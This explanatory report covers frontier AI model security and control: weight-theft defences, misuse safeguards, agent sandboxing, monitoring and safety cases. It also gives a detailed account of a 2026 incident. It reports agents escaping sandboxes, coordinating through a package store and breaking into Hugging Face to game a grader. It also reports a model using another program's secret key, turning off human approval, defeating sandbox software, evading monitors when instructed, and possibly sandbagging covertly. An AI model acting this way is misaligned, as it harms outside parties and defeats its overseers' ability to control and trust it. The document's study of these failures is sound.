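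Individual allowances can add up to more than a company intended. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might receive one gigabyte of output a month, and that there might be 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher could take 12 gigabytes a year, about 1% of the model. All 50 accounts together could take 600 gigabytes a year, six times the size of the compressed version. Fifty people are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder who took over the server that enforces the allowances could take that much without their help. A limit on the total is safer, and at SL4 RAND wants hardware to enforce it, such as a cable that cannot carry data any faster, because an intruder who can rewrite software still can't change the cable remotely.

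RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits were practical. Some called them incredibly useful and nearly painless, while others called them both ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. The size of the limit may explain the disagreement. Thirteen kilobits a second is about 1,600 characters, or half a page of text, shared among everyone who uses that installation of the model. That might be enough for a small research team, but not for a public chatbot with thousands of simultaneous users, even if the company compressed the text.

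The limits fit better inside a laboratory, and the SL5 Task Force has built its plans around them. The group's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), proposes a physical cap on all data leaving the area that holds the weights. To stay under the cap, a company could send out only the model's answers, without its intermediate reasoning, or move systems that use a lot of data into the protected area. The cap would slow a model that tried to copy itself out as much as it would slow a spy. But the method assumes that the weights are much larger than the output the company needs. If a future model is small and still dangerous, a cap low enough to protect it might leave researchers with almost no output.

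Even if the network connection is slow, someone could still carry a model out on a disk, because a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. The upper security levels therefore include guards, searches and bans on phones near the machines.

### Protecting a model while it runs

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. While they are decrypted, an attacker who controls the computer may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor has a sealed area that not even the machine's administrator can look inside. This area holds its own decryption key and runs only code the company has approved in advance, and that code returns only the model's answer.

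This was one of only two points on which RAND found overwhelming agreement among its experts in 2024, although the technology for AI chips was not yet ready for everyday use. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, protecting memory and checking code depend on the host computer's central processor, though ideally the AI chip's security would not depend on its host. The makers do not claim to protect against attackers with physical access. There is also no protection yet against attackers combining permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone.

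These problems are in the design of the chip, so a company cannot fix them by buying more security software, and a new design takes years. Thiergart and colleagues urge AI developers to press chipmakers now, while future products are still being designed. Nvidia, a chipmaker, signed the Accord, which has no commitment about chip security.

### Protecting a model from tampering

RAND limited its 2024 report to theft, but some of the same measures also protect against tampering. For example, a company can keep a "gold image", a locked reference copy of the software that guards the weights. It regularly compares a short digital fingerprint of this copy with that of the software in use, and the two will differ if anyone has changed even a single character. RAND notes that companies could extend this method to the rest of the system.

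A fingerprint can show only that something has changed since the company took it. It cannot reveal a backdoor that the model learned in training, because the company would have fingerprinted a model that was already sabotaged. An attacker might be able to plant such a backdoor without a break-in, because developers gather much of their training data from public websites. The attacker could publish poisoned material and wait for the developer to collect it.

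In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues require outside data to go first to a staging area that is physically separate from the company's internal systems. Automated software there looks for poisoned examples and hidden instructions, people review what it flags, and only material that passes may enter the internal systems. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers and that a full solution needs a research breakthrough, but the staging area at least stops material from entering unexamined.

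Where two protected sites exchange data, the draft requires at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw or hidden backdoor in one leaves the other intact. Using two suppliers makes sense for network encryptors because they are inexpensive compared with the model they protect. It is harder to do with AI chips. Someone who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass every later safeguard, but no company is likely to train each model on two makers' chips as a precaution.

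### What companies commit to

The Accord has no commitment on model weights, so the public has to check each company's own policy to learn what protection to expect. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their protections very differently.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how its safeguards should grow with its models. Earlier versions required a stricter security standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that reached certain dangerous capabilities. In October 2024 the company published a detailed but non-binding list of the controls it planned for that standard. In May 2025 it narrowed the standard's scope. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

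Excluding skilled insiders leaves a large gap, since a skilled engineer with legitimate access is among the people best placed to steal a model. RAND's SL3 covers insiders regardless of skill. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, but that is a commentator's estimate, and Anthropic's standard seems to set a lower bar for protection against insiders.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and version 3.3 took effect on 26 May. The rewrite added a separate *Frontier Safety Roadmap* for detailed goals and *Risk Reports* covering all of the company's deployed models. To find Anthropic's current security target, a reader probably has to consult all three.

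OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It commits OpenAI to protecting its critical assets, including weights and training data, from unauthorised access, disclosure or compromise, with layered controls for networks, devices and staff. OpenAI also cites outside assessments such as SOC 2. Its older *Preparedness Framework*, which it still uses, requires safeguards for models with the most dangerous capabilities, even during development. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company was preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026.

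| | Attackers covered | Measures named | Attackers excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, as amended in May 2025 | Outside attackers and less sophisticated insiders | Planned in 2024: approval by several people, temporary access, hardware keys, approved software only, fake weights, outside attack tests | Sophisticated insiders, and insiders compromised by a state |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* | Anyone without authorisation; the statement of aims singles out no class | Encryption, approval by several people, multi-factor login, detailed logs, continuous monitoring | None in the statement of aims |
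| SL5 Task Force draft, March 2026 | The most capable states at their most determined | Isolated network, physical cap on outgoing data, two-person rule, secure chips, screening of outside data | None, though measures specific to misaligned models are still to come |

OpenAI's aim sounds broader than Anthropic's, but a promise to prevent all unauthorised access is hard to test, because no company can keep it against every attacker. Anthropic's exclusions are more useful because they reveal unflattering limits, which let a customer decide whether to worry about a bribed engineer. The best commitment would name an attacker, as RAND's scale does, and include measures that an outsider could check.

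Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary route to meeting the EU's AI Act, commit to setting a security goal that names the attackers their measures should stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others the company should expect given what its models can do. The company therefore decides whether to include foreign intelligence services. Signatories also commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, meaning one that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). RAND describes SL2 as mainly the thorough use of current best practice, so a company that took this commitment seriously in its security work would presumably aim higher than SL2.

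### Can a company keep out a state?

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Some of its experts believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 to make the highest security level, SL5, achievable. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its participants include AI company decision-makers, national security leaders, data centre operators and chip providers. They want companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. They plan for an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public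 knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

RAND's verdict and the Task Force's ambition conflict less than they appear to, because RAND doubted that anyone could defend an *internet-connected* system against a determined state with standard products, and the Task Force gives up the internet connection. It intends SL5 mainly for a company that uses its most valuable model for internal research rather than to serve the public. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves", sealed areas within a network that has no outside connection. To sell access to the same model over the internet, the company would need a less protected copy, which a thief would target instead.

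The controls would still hinder research considerably. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive programming inside the enclaves, so all code must be tested and signed before it runs near the weights. Researchers therefore couldn't fix a program there by changing one line and immediately rerunning it, though they could run quick experiments in confined machines elsewhere on the isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues are less sure how to train one model across several sites. Each enclave must stay within a single building, and any transfer above the data cap must travel on encrypted disks, but the groups of chips training a large model normally exchange updates constantly. They tentatively suggest carrying the updates between sites once a day, and concede that training across sites may prove infeasible.

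Even the middle levels would disrupt how researchers work now. RAND warns that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings give full access to the weights, which is not allowed at SL3. At SL4, common machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it relies on so many outside components. RAND would also give the security team about 100 people and a veto over decisions that weaken security, even when product managers object. In August 2026, eWeek reported that OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards, and that tighter containment might slow training in general.

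The hardest problem may be the staff. A government can investigate someone's finances, family and foreign contacts before granting a security clearance, but a private employer has far weaker powers, and a foreign state may resort to bribery or blackmail. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of vetting, with two people from the highest grade present whenever anyone enters the most sensitive areas. They leave open whether private vetting can be good enough without government involvement. Nevo goes further and calls for a national sprint towards SL5. But RAND's analysis assumes a foreign attacker, and a company would find its weights much harder to protect if its own government wanted them and was prepared to operate against it at home.

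A determined state might steal the techniques and design knowledge behind a model instead of its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to this knowledge and identifies 44 ways of stealing it. Limiting outgoing data does little to prevent such theft, since an engineer can give away some of these ideas in a short conversation. The thief would still need the chips and money to train a model, which a well-resourced state could find.

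So far, the case that SL5 is attainable rests on a preliminary and admittedly unfinished design. The sceptics may be right about the most determined states. But that would be a poor reason to stop at SL2, because very few thefts would become a state's top priority, and each level forces an attacker to spend more time and take more risks. Secure buildings and new chips also take years to develop, so a company that waits until it has a model worth spending a billion dollars to steal will have to protect it with whatever it has already built.

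### Models whose weights are public

None of this protects a model after its developer has published the weights. Several signatories, including Meta and Google, release some of these "open-weight" models. Anyone can download one, study it, adapt it and run it without paying the developer or sending it private data, which particularly benefits researchers and small companies. But RAND points out that securing particular copies has no value once the weights are public. The developer also can't suspend a user's account, add a better filter to copies already in circulation, or recall a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected from its tests.

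Security still matters before the release because a developer may need weeks to test a model and decide whether to publish it, and a theft in that period would take away its control over that decision. Integrity matters after the release too, since a criminal could add a backdoor to an open-weight model and offer the altered version for download under the original name. If the developer publishes a fingerprint of the genuine file, careful users can check their download against it, although this won't detect a backdoor that was already there when the developer released the model.

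Security controls can't keep a model's weights from outsiders once they are published, so the safeguard is the decision whether to publish them. RAND recommends basing that decision on whether the model's risks justify controlling access, which requires good tests of what the model can do before anyone outside the company has it. The Accord leaves the decision to the companies, so a signatory could guard one model at SL4 while publishing the weights of another with similar abilities.

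## What controls cover dangerous uses and unintended actions by the model?

A model can cause serious harm even if nobody steals it. A customer might use it to attack a hospital's network, or an agent with an ordinary task might break into a system that its user never mentioned. The Accord's first layer, the internal controls, covers both dangers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes the same two dangers for GPT-6 Astra, which the company began releasing in September 2026. Unauthorised actions by the model are a danger even before release, because the developer runs it during training and testing.

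### From a test to a decision

To manage these dangers, developers usually test the model for a dangerous ability, compare the result with a threshold they set in advance, apply the matching safeguards, and decide whether to release, restrict or withhold the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by a research organisation that tests frontier models, reports that developers typically test during training, before deployment and after deployment. Their policies also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards are too weak.

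OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model High if it can write working attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, or if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only the goal.

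| Step | What OpenAI did with Astra |
|---|---|
| Test | Ran automated tests and expert assessments, which showed large gains in cyber ability |
| Threshold | Said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical, and on 1 September that Astra met it |
| Safeguards | Tightened isolation, monitored every use with tools, strengthened refusals, restricted risky accounts |
| Decision | Began the release on 3 September, but kept advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers |

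OpenAI tightened the controls on Astra before it was sure the model had reached the Critical level. It announced its suspicion in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and formally placed Astra at that level 25 days later. If it had waited, the model would have spent those weeks under weaker controls.

The tests were hard to interpret. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra's training data may have included some of these flaws. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser, supervising it for safety but giving it no ideas. Its attack succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this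 version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

The security company Irregular, which also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Careful people could disagree about whether this evidence satisfies the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" in OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI took the more cautious view, but another company might not, especially if a competitor were about to launch.

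Numerical thresholds still require judgement. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and its threshold is 80%, the experts' score. Astra scored 63%, but it refused many of the questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure, and it rated Astra High for biological and chemical dangers.

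For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI also tested a version of the model that it had trained not to refuse. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests. On the test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, its best score was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set three of these four thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it calls them preliminary.

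None of these tests measures chemical weapons knowledge directly. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, so it prioritises biology tests and uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. The Accord names chemical threats separately. An auditor might reasonably want a chemistry test too, because a model could improve at chemistry without getting much better at virology.

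A developer can also rely on its assessment of an earlier model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasons that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. This saves effort, but any mistake in the Fable 5 assessment carries over to the new model, and a model that is no more capable overall might still be better at a particular dangerous task.

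A developer may decide to hold a model back long before release. A badly aligned model that runs code during reinforcement learning can do damage before training ends. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in this kind of training for its latest models. OpenAI held back its largest run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place.

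Some problems appear only when a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July a model built for long tasks failed, while staff were trying it out, in ways that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and later restored limited access with closer monitoring. These steps work better when they are repeated, so that each failure adds a test for the next model.

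### Barriers against misuse

The first barrier is the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Developers test these refusals with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around them. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap probably overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI generates its standard jailbreak prompts using programs instructed to defeat its older models.

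Stronger refusals also block more harmless requests. On the most severe biology requests, the share of safe responses rose from 94.3% for Sol to 99.8% for Astra. Over the same period, the share of harmless biology requests that the model wrongly refused doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

Programs called classifiers provide a separate safeguard. For Astra, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, a slower model compares the answer with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier examines Astra's internal activity as it writes. If this activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a further check determines whether to block it.

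OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. But if both follow the same written policy, neither would cover what that policy leaves out.

Account monitoring covers patterns that no single message reveals. For example, weeks of requests for help with one restricted procedure deserve a closer look, while a single question about how a known virus spreads probably comes from a student. When an account passes a set level of risk, OpenAI may review it automatically or by hand, make the model more cautious with that account, or ban the user. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that one person's misconduct doesn't have to end everyone else's access.

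How much an occasional safeguard failure matters depends on the user's expertise. OpenAI expects a novice trying to make a known biological weapon to need repeated, tailored help, so it worries less about a single harmful answer than about a series of them, which refusals and bans can interrupt. An expert might need only one missing idea, so this reasoning would be much weaker for a model that reached the Critical level in biology.

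### Full abilities for a few

In cybersecurity, developers can check who a customer is and give different customers different versions of the model's safeguards. Refusing more requests from everyone would hurt defenders, who often have to write the same attack code as criminals to prove that a flaw is dangerous.

OpenAI first gave Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for authorised defensive work. Organisations apply for their teams, individuals verify their identity, and members must turn on stronger account security. Under Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92% of requests to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, compared with 2.4% under the standard safeguards. OpenAI still monitors members and limits what they can do. In a broader test of advanced cyber tasks, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of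 requests under Daybreak Blue.

Anthropic offers two versions of the model with the same weights, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Only vetted partners that defend critical software can use Mythos 5. Fable 5 is available to everyone and has additional safeguards against misuse. On tests where these safeguards trigger, its scores fall to about the level of Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

Staged access is useful if defenders can repair flaws before attackers get comparable tools. That requires reaching the people who maintain the software, but some widely used programs rely on a few volunteers who may never apply for access. Defenders also lose their head start once another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker restrictions. Attackers also have reason to steal vetted accounts, which is presumably why OpenAI requires stronger account security.

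### Controls around agents

Customer checks don't help when an honest customer's agent exceeds its instructions. OpenAI regards the model's alignment as the main protection against this, but the evidence for Astra's alignment varies a lot between tests. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted a tempting target outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55% of attempts, while Astra never did.

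Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, got a less reassuring result. It simulated hard hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When AISI's instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra could not reach any real systems, and it often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, so the rates could differ in real work. Still, stating clearly what an agent may access seems to be an easy and effective precaution.

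The agent can ignore it, so engineers also add controls that don't depend on the agent's compliance. The table uses the example of an agent that repairs a shop's website.

| Control | What it is for | For the website agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Keeps the agent's code away from other systems | It works on a copy of the site on a separate machine |
| Least privilege | Gives the agent only the access its task requires | It can edit pages but not open customer records |
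| Short-lived credentials | Limit how long a misused login remains valid | Its login expires after an hour |
| Blocked outgoing traffic | Prevents data leaks and attacks on outsiders | It can contact only two approved addresses |
| Action monitoring | Detects steps outside the task | An attempt to open the payroll raises an alarm |
| Human approval | Puts a person before steps that are hard to undo | The owner confirms before the new site goes live |
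| Shutdown | Ends the work when something has gone wrong | Staff can stop the agent and cancel its login |

OpenAI's tests show why these controls are necessary. It had Astra use simulated tools to continue 54,218 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to coding agents. A monitor flagged 34 runs for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. That is about one in 1,600, or half the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a company running a million such tasks a day would get about 630 flags.

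In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret key belonging to another program and used it to read the company's Slack messages. With least privilege, Astra would not have had access to the key. Human approval is a weak control if the agent can change the settings that enforce it. In another flagged run, a user wanted an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, and Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the requirement that a human approve each action.

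OpenAI also gives agents a policy on when to ask for the user's approval, for example before making certain purchases. In deliberately tricky office tasks, this policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The policy helps most with a less careful model, and Astra's remaining mistakes may be cases where it fails to detect that it should ask.

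Sandboxes have a different weakness because a model can use its cyber skills against them. OpenAI tested models against 22 pieces of software inspired by those in its internal systems, including some that filter outgoing traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol defeated one and Astra defeated ten. OpenAI notes that other barriers surround these components, so its security doesn't depend on them alone. But a gain in one ability weakened several kinds of barrier at once, so the model's skill is a common cause of failure. A sandbox that was strong enough for an earlier model therefore needs to be tested again with a new one.

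The last resort is to stop the agent. During internal training and testing, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. However, a dangerous agent could keep working for about an hour, so the sandbox has to contain it for at least that long.

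For customers, the monitor runs alongside the agent and can automatically pause a conversation. OpenAI warns that harm may occur before the monitor intervenes, and that its capabilities vary by product.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate alarm can be wrong nearly every time it sounds when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions a day, 10 of which are harmful, and an alarm catches 99% of harmful actions and misfires on 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it will catch about 10 harmful actions (0.99 × 10 = 9.9) and raise about 10,000 false alarms (0.001 × 9,999,990), so about one alarm in a thousand will be real.

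If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all would take about 830 hours a day, and the company would need just over 100 full-time staff to do it. They would spend nearly all their time dismissing false alarms, and might well dismiss a real one out of habit. Automatically pausing every flagged task would be quicker, but it would interrupt about 10,000 legitimate tasks a day.

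A second review stage makes this manageable. The company could pass the flagged actions to a slower and more expensive model that examines everything the agent did before and after each one. Assume that this reviewer confirms 95% of the harmful actions it receives and 1% of the false alarms.

| | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm only | 9.9 of 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | About 830 hours a day |
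| With a second stage | 9.4 of 10 | 100 | 8.6% | About 9 hours a day |

One or two people could now check every alarm. The expensive reviewer examines only one action in a thousand, so the company can afford a good one. However, the system misses about six harmful actions every ten days instead of one. A company might accept that miss rate for deleted files but not for attacks on other companies, and could send the most serious alarms straight to a person.

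The 1% figure is also optimistic if the company measured it on ordinary actions. The reviewer receives only actions that the first alarm has already flagged, and a similar model may wrongly flag them for the same reasons.

OpenAI's internal monitoring follows this pattern. Classifiers that need little compute check every token the model produces and pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors.

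As models become better aligned, a larger share of alarms is false. If a new model takes only one harmful action a day instead of ten, the first alarm still raises 10,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. The model does less harm, but staff have even less reason to take any one alarm seriously. To keep their attention, the company has to reduce false alarms as its models improve.

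Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that false alarms from its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, users may be able to review what the agent did and let it continue. Users are well placed to judge whether the agent exceeded its instructions, because they know what those were, but someone else has to decide when the user is suspected of misuse.

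### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This gives a monitor more evidence than the actions alone. If an agent deletes a folder, the reasoning may show whether it mistook the folder for an old copy or deleted it to hide a failed test.

OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra tends to write less of it and to leave out evidence that a monitor needs. It also has much more control over what it writes when someone tells it to reason in a particular way. AISI estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra can solve maths problems that take a person about nine times as long as those Sol can solve, which leaves a monitor with less to read.

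Monitors that also see an agent's actions do much better. In most of OpenAI's tests, they caught nearly all openly destructive behaviour, though Astra sometimes evaded them when testers told it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

The most troubling case is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It may involve no visibly suspicious action, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacks an ability or is hiding it. OpenAI concludes that it would probably not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Capability test scores determine which safeguards apply, so a model that hid an ability could stay below the threshold and avoid them.

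Nobody has shown that Astra evades monitoring without being told to. OpenAI's findings come mostly from tests in which the company instructed the model to do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and the company therefore considered the release justified.

One difficulty with this argument is that some of the evidence for better alignment comes from reading the model's reasoning. In the simulation with 54,218 tasks, OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought. If Astra reveals less there, it would be flagged less often even if it behaved no better. This can't explain all of the improvement, because the test with the planted target measured what the model did, and Astra never attacked. But models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6%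 of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found higher rates of such mentions in its own tests and did not regard Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in those tests as substantial evidence about its alignment.

OpenAI promises not to accept further losses beyond an unpublished limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. Monitoring a model's internal activity might replace some of what the written reasoning used to provide, but OpenAI is still investigating this.

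### Arguing that a model is safe enough

A safety case is meant to give a company good reason to believe that a model is safe, which passing every test on its list may not do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. Development includes training, so a company could require a safety case before a training run starts or continues.

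Suppose a company wants to continue a training run in which the model writes and executes code. It claims the run won't harm anyone outside the company, because the model can't leave its sandbox and because staff would stop it in time if it did. To support the first claim, the company would need tests in which a model at least as skilled as the one in training attacks the sandbox. To support the second, it would need evidence that the monitor would alert staff and drills that measure how long they take to respond.

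Readers can examine the evidence for each claim, so they can see what has to change when the evidence changes. If the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning and the next version writes less of it, the claim that staff would stop the model in time no longer holds. The company then has to find other evidence, add a barrier or stop the run. If it only had to meet a simple list of required safeguards, it could still report that monitoring was in place.

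OpenAI did something similar in August, when it held back its largest run and used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. It said it now requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. A full safety case would also explain how that evidence supports the decision to continue.

A company that writes its own safety case is likely to look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. Confidence in the safety case therefore depends on a reviewer with enough expertise to find weak claims and enough authority to delay the run. The Accord doesn't require safety cases, but one would help its internal team, outside auditor and board committee by setting out why the company considers its controls sufficient.

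## What did the incidents of 2026 show about these controls?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI took another week to discover that they were its own.

OpenAI and METR each published a detailed account on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report traced what the agents did and explained which controls had failed. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Their remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, so what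 the public knows about the failed controls comes mainly from OpenAI, which ran them.

### Two months of warnings

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking exercises. Each requires an agent to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capability, so it turned off the filters its products use to block hacking and relied on isolation instead. The agents had no direct connection to the internet and no approved way to contact each other. But they could all reach Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and Artifactory could reach the internet.

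Agents had been misusing this store since the spring, at first during training.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other notes in the store, then used it to reach the internet | An internal team saw both kinds of activity in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
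| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it crashed | Responders found the takeover, took the store offline and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's own research servers | An alert led staff to the agents, and a day later to the link with Hugging Face |

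On 27 June, the on-call staff correctly worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the store as a message board and as a route to other systems, but they let the run continue. Eight days later, the leaders who dealt with the crash did not know about the message board or what it meant. Their team closed the routes it knew about, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

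The alarm worked on 27 June, so a better one would not have helped. OpenAI seems to have lacked both a rule that a test must stop after such a finding and a person whose job was to connect May's observation with June's alert.

### The attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible left a request for help in the rebuilt store. Within six hours, 76 agents had posted nearly 2,000 messages. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack.

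On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them. The next day, agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on its servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level control over several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 servers in all and downloaded four private code repositories. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped abruptly early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

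The agents were trying to cheat on their test. They worked out within hours how to produce the flags, but they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and believed a grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI had never built that check into its version, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags without the attack.

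Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026), so a monitor that checked only for hostility might have found very little.

Impossible exercises made the problem much worse. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. An easy precaution would have been to let agents report that a task couldn't be done, and to reward them when they were right. OpenAI is now training its models this way. Removing every unsolved exercise would be a poor substitute, because a test of maximum ability needs some tasks that no earlier model could do.

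### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that an AI agent system was behind them, but did not know which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

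OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

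From the first break-in to the identification took nine days. From the first unauthorised internet access in May, it took eight weeks.

The response on 19 July was slow too. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and took full control of one of the machines hosting their environment. An intruder with a monitoring tool's credentials may be able to interfere with it, so OpenAI might have lost its best source of alerts if the response had taken a few more hours.

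OpenAI's current rule for its most severe alerts gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If staff had followed it that day, the pause would have come at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. This assumes that someone would have classed the alert as that severe, but it began as a report of odd requests to an identity system, which may not have looked like an emergency.

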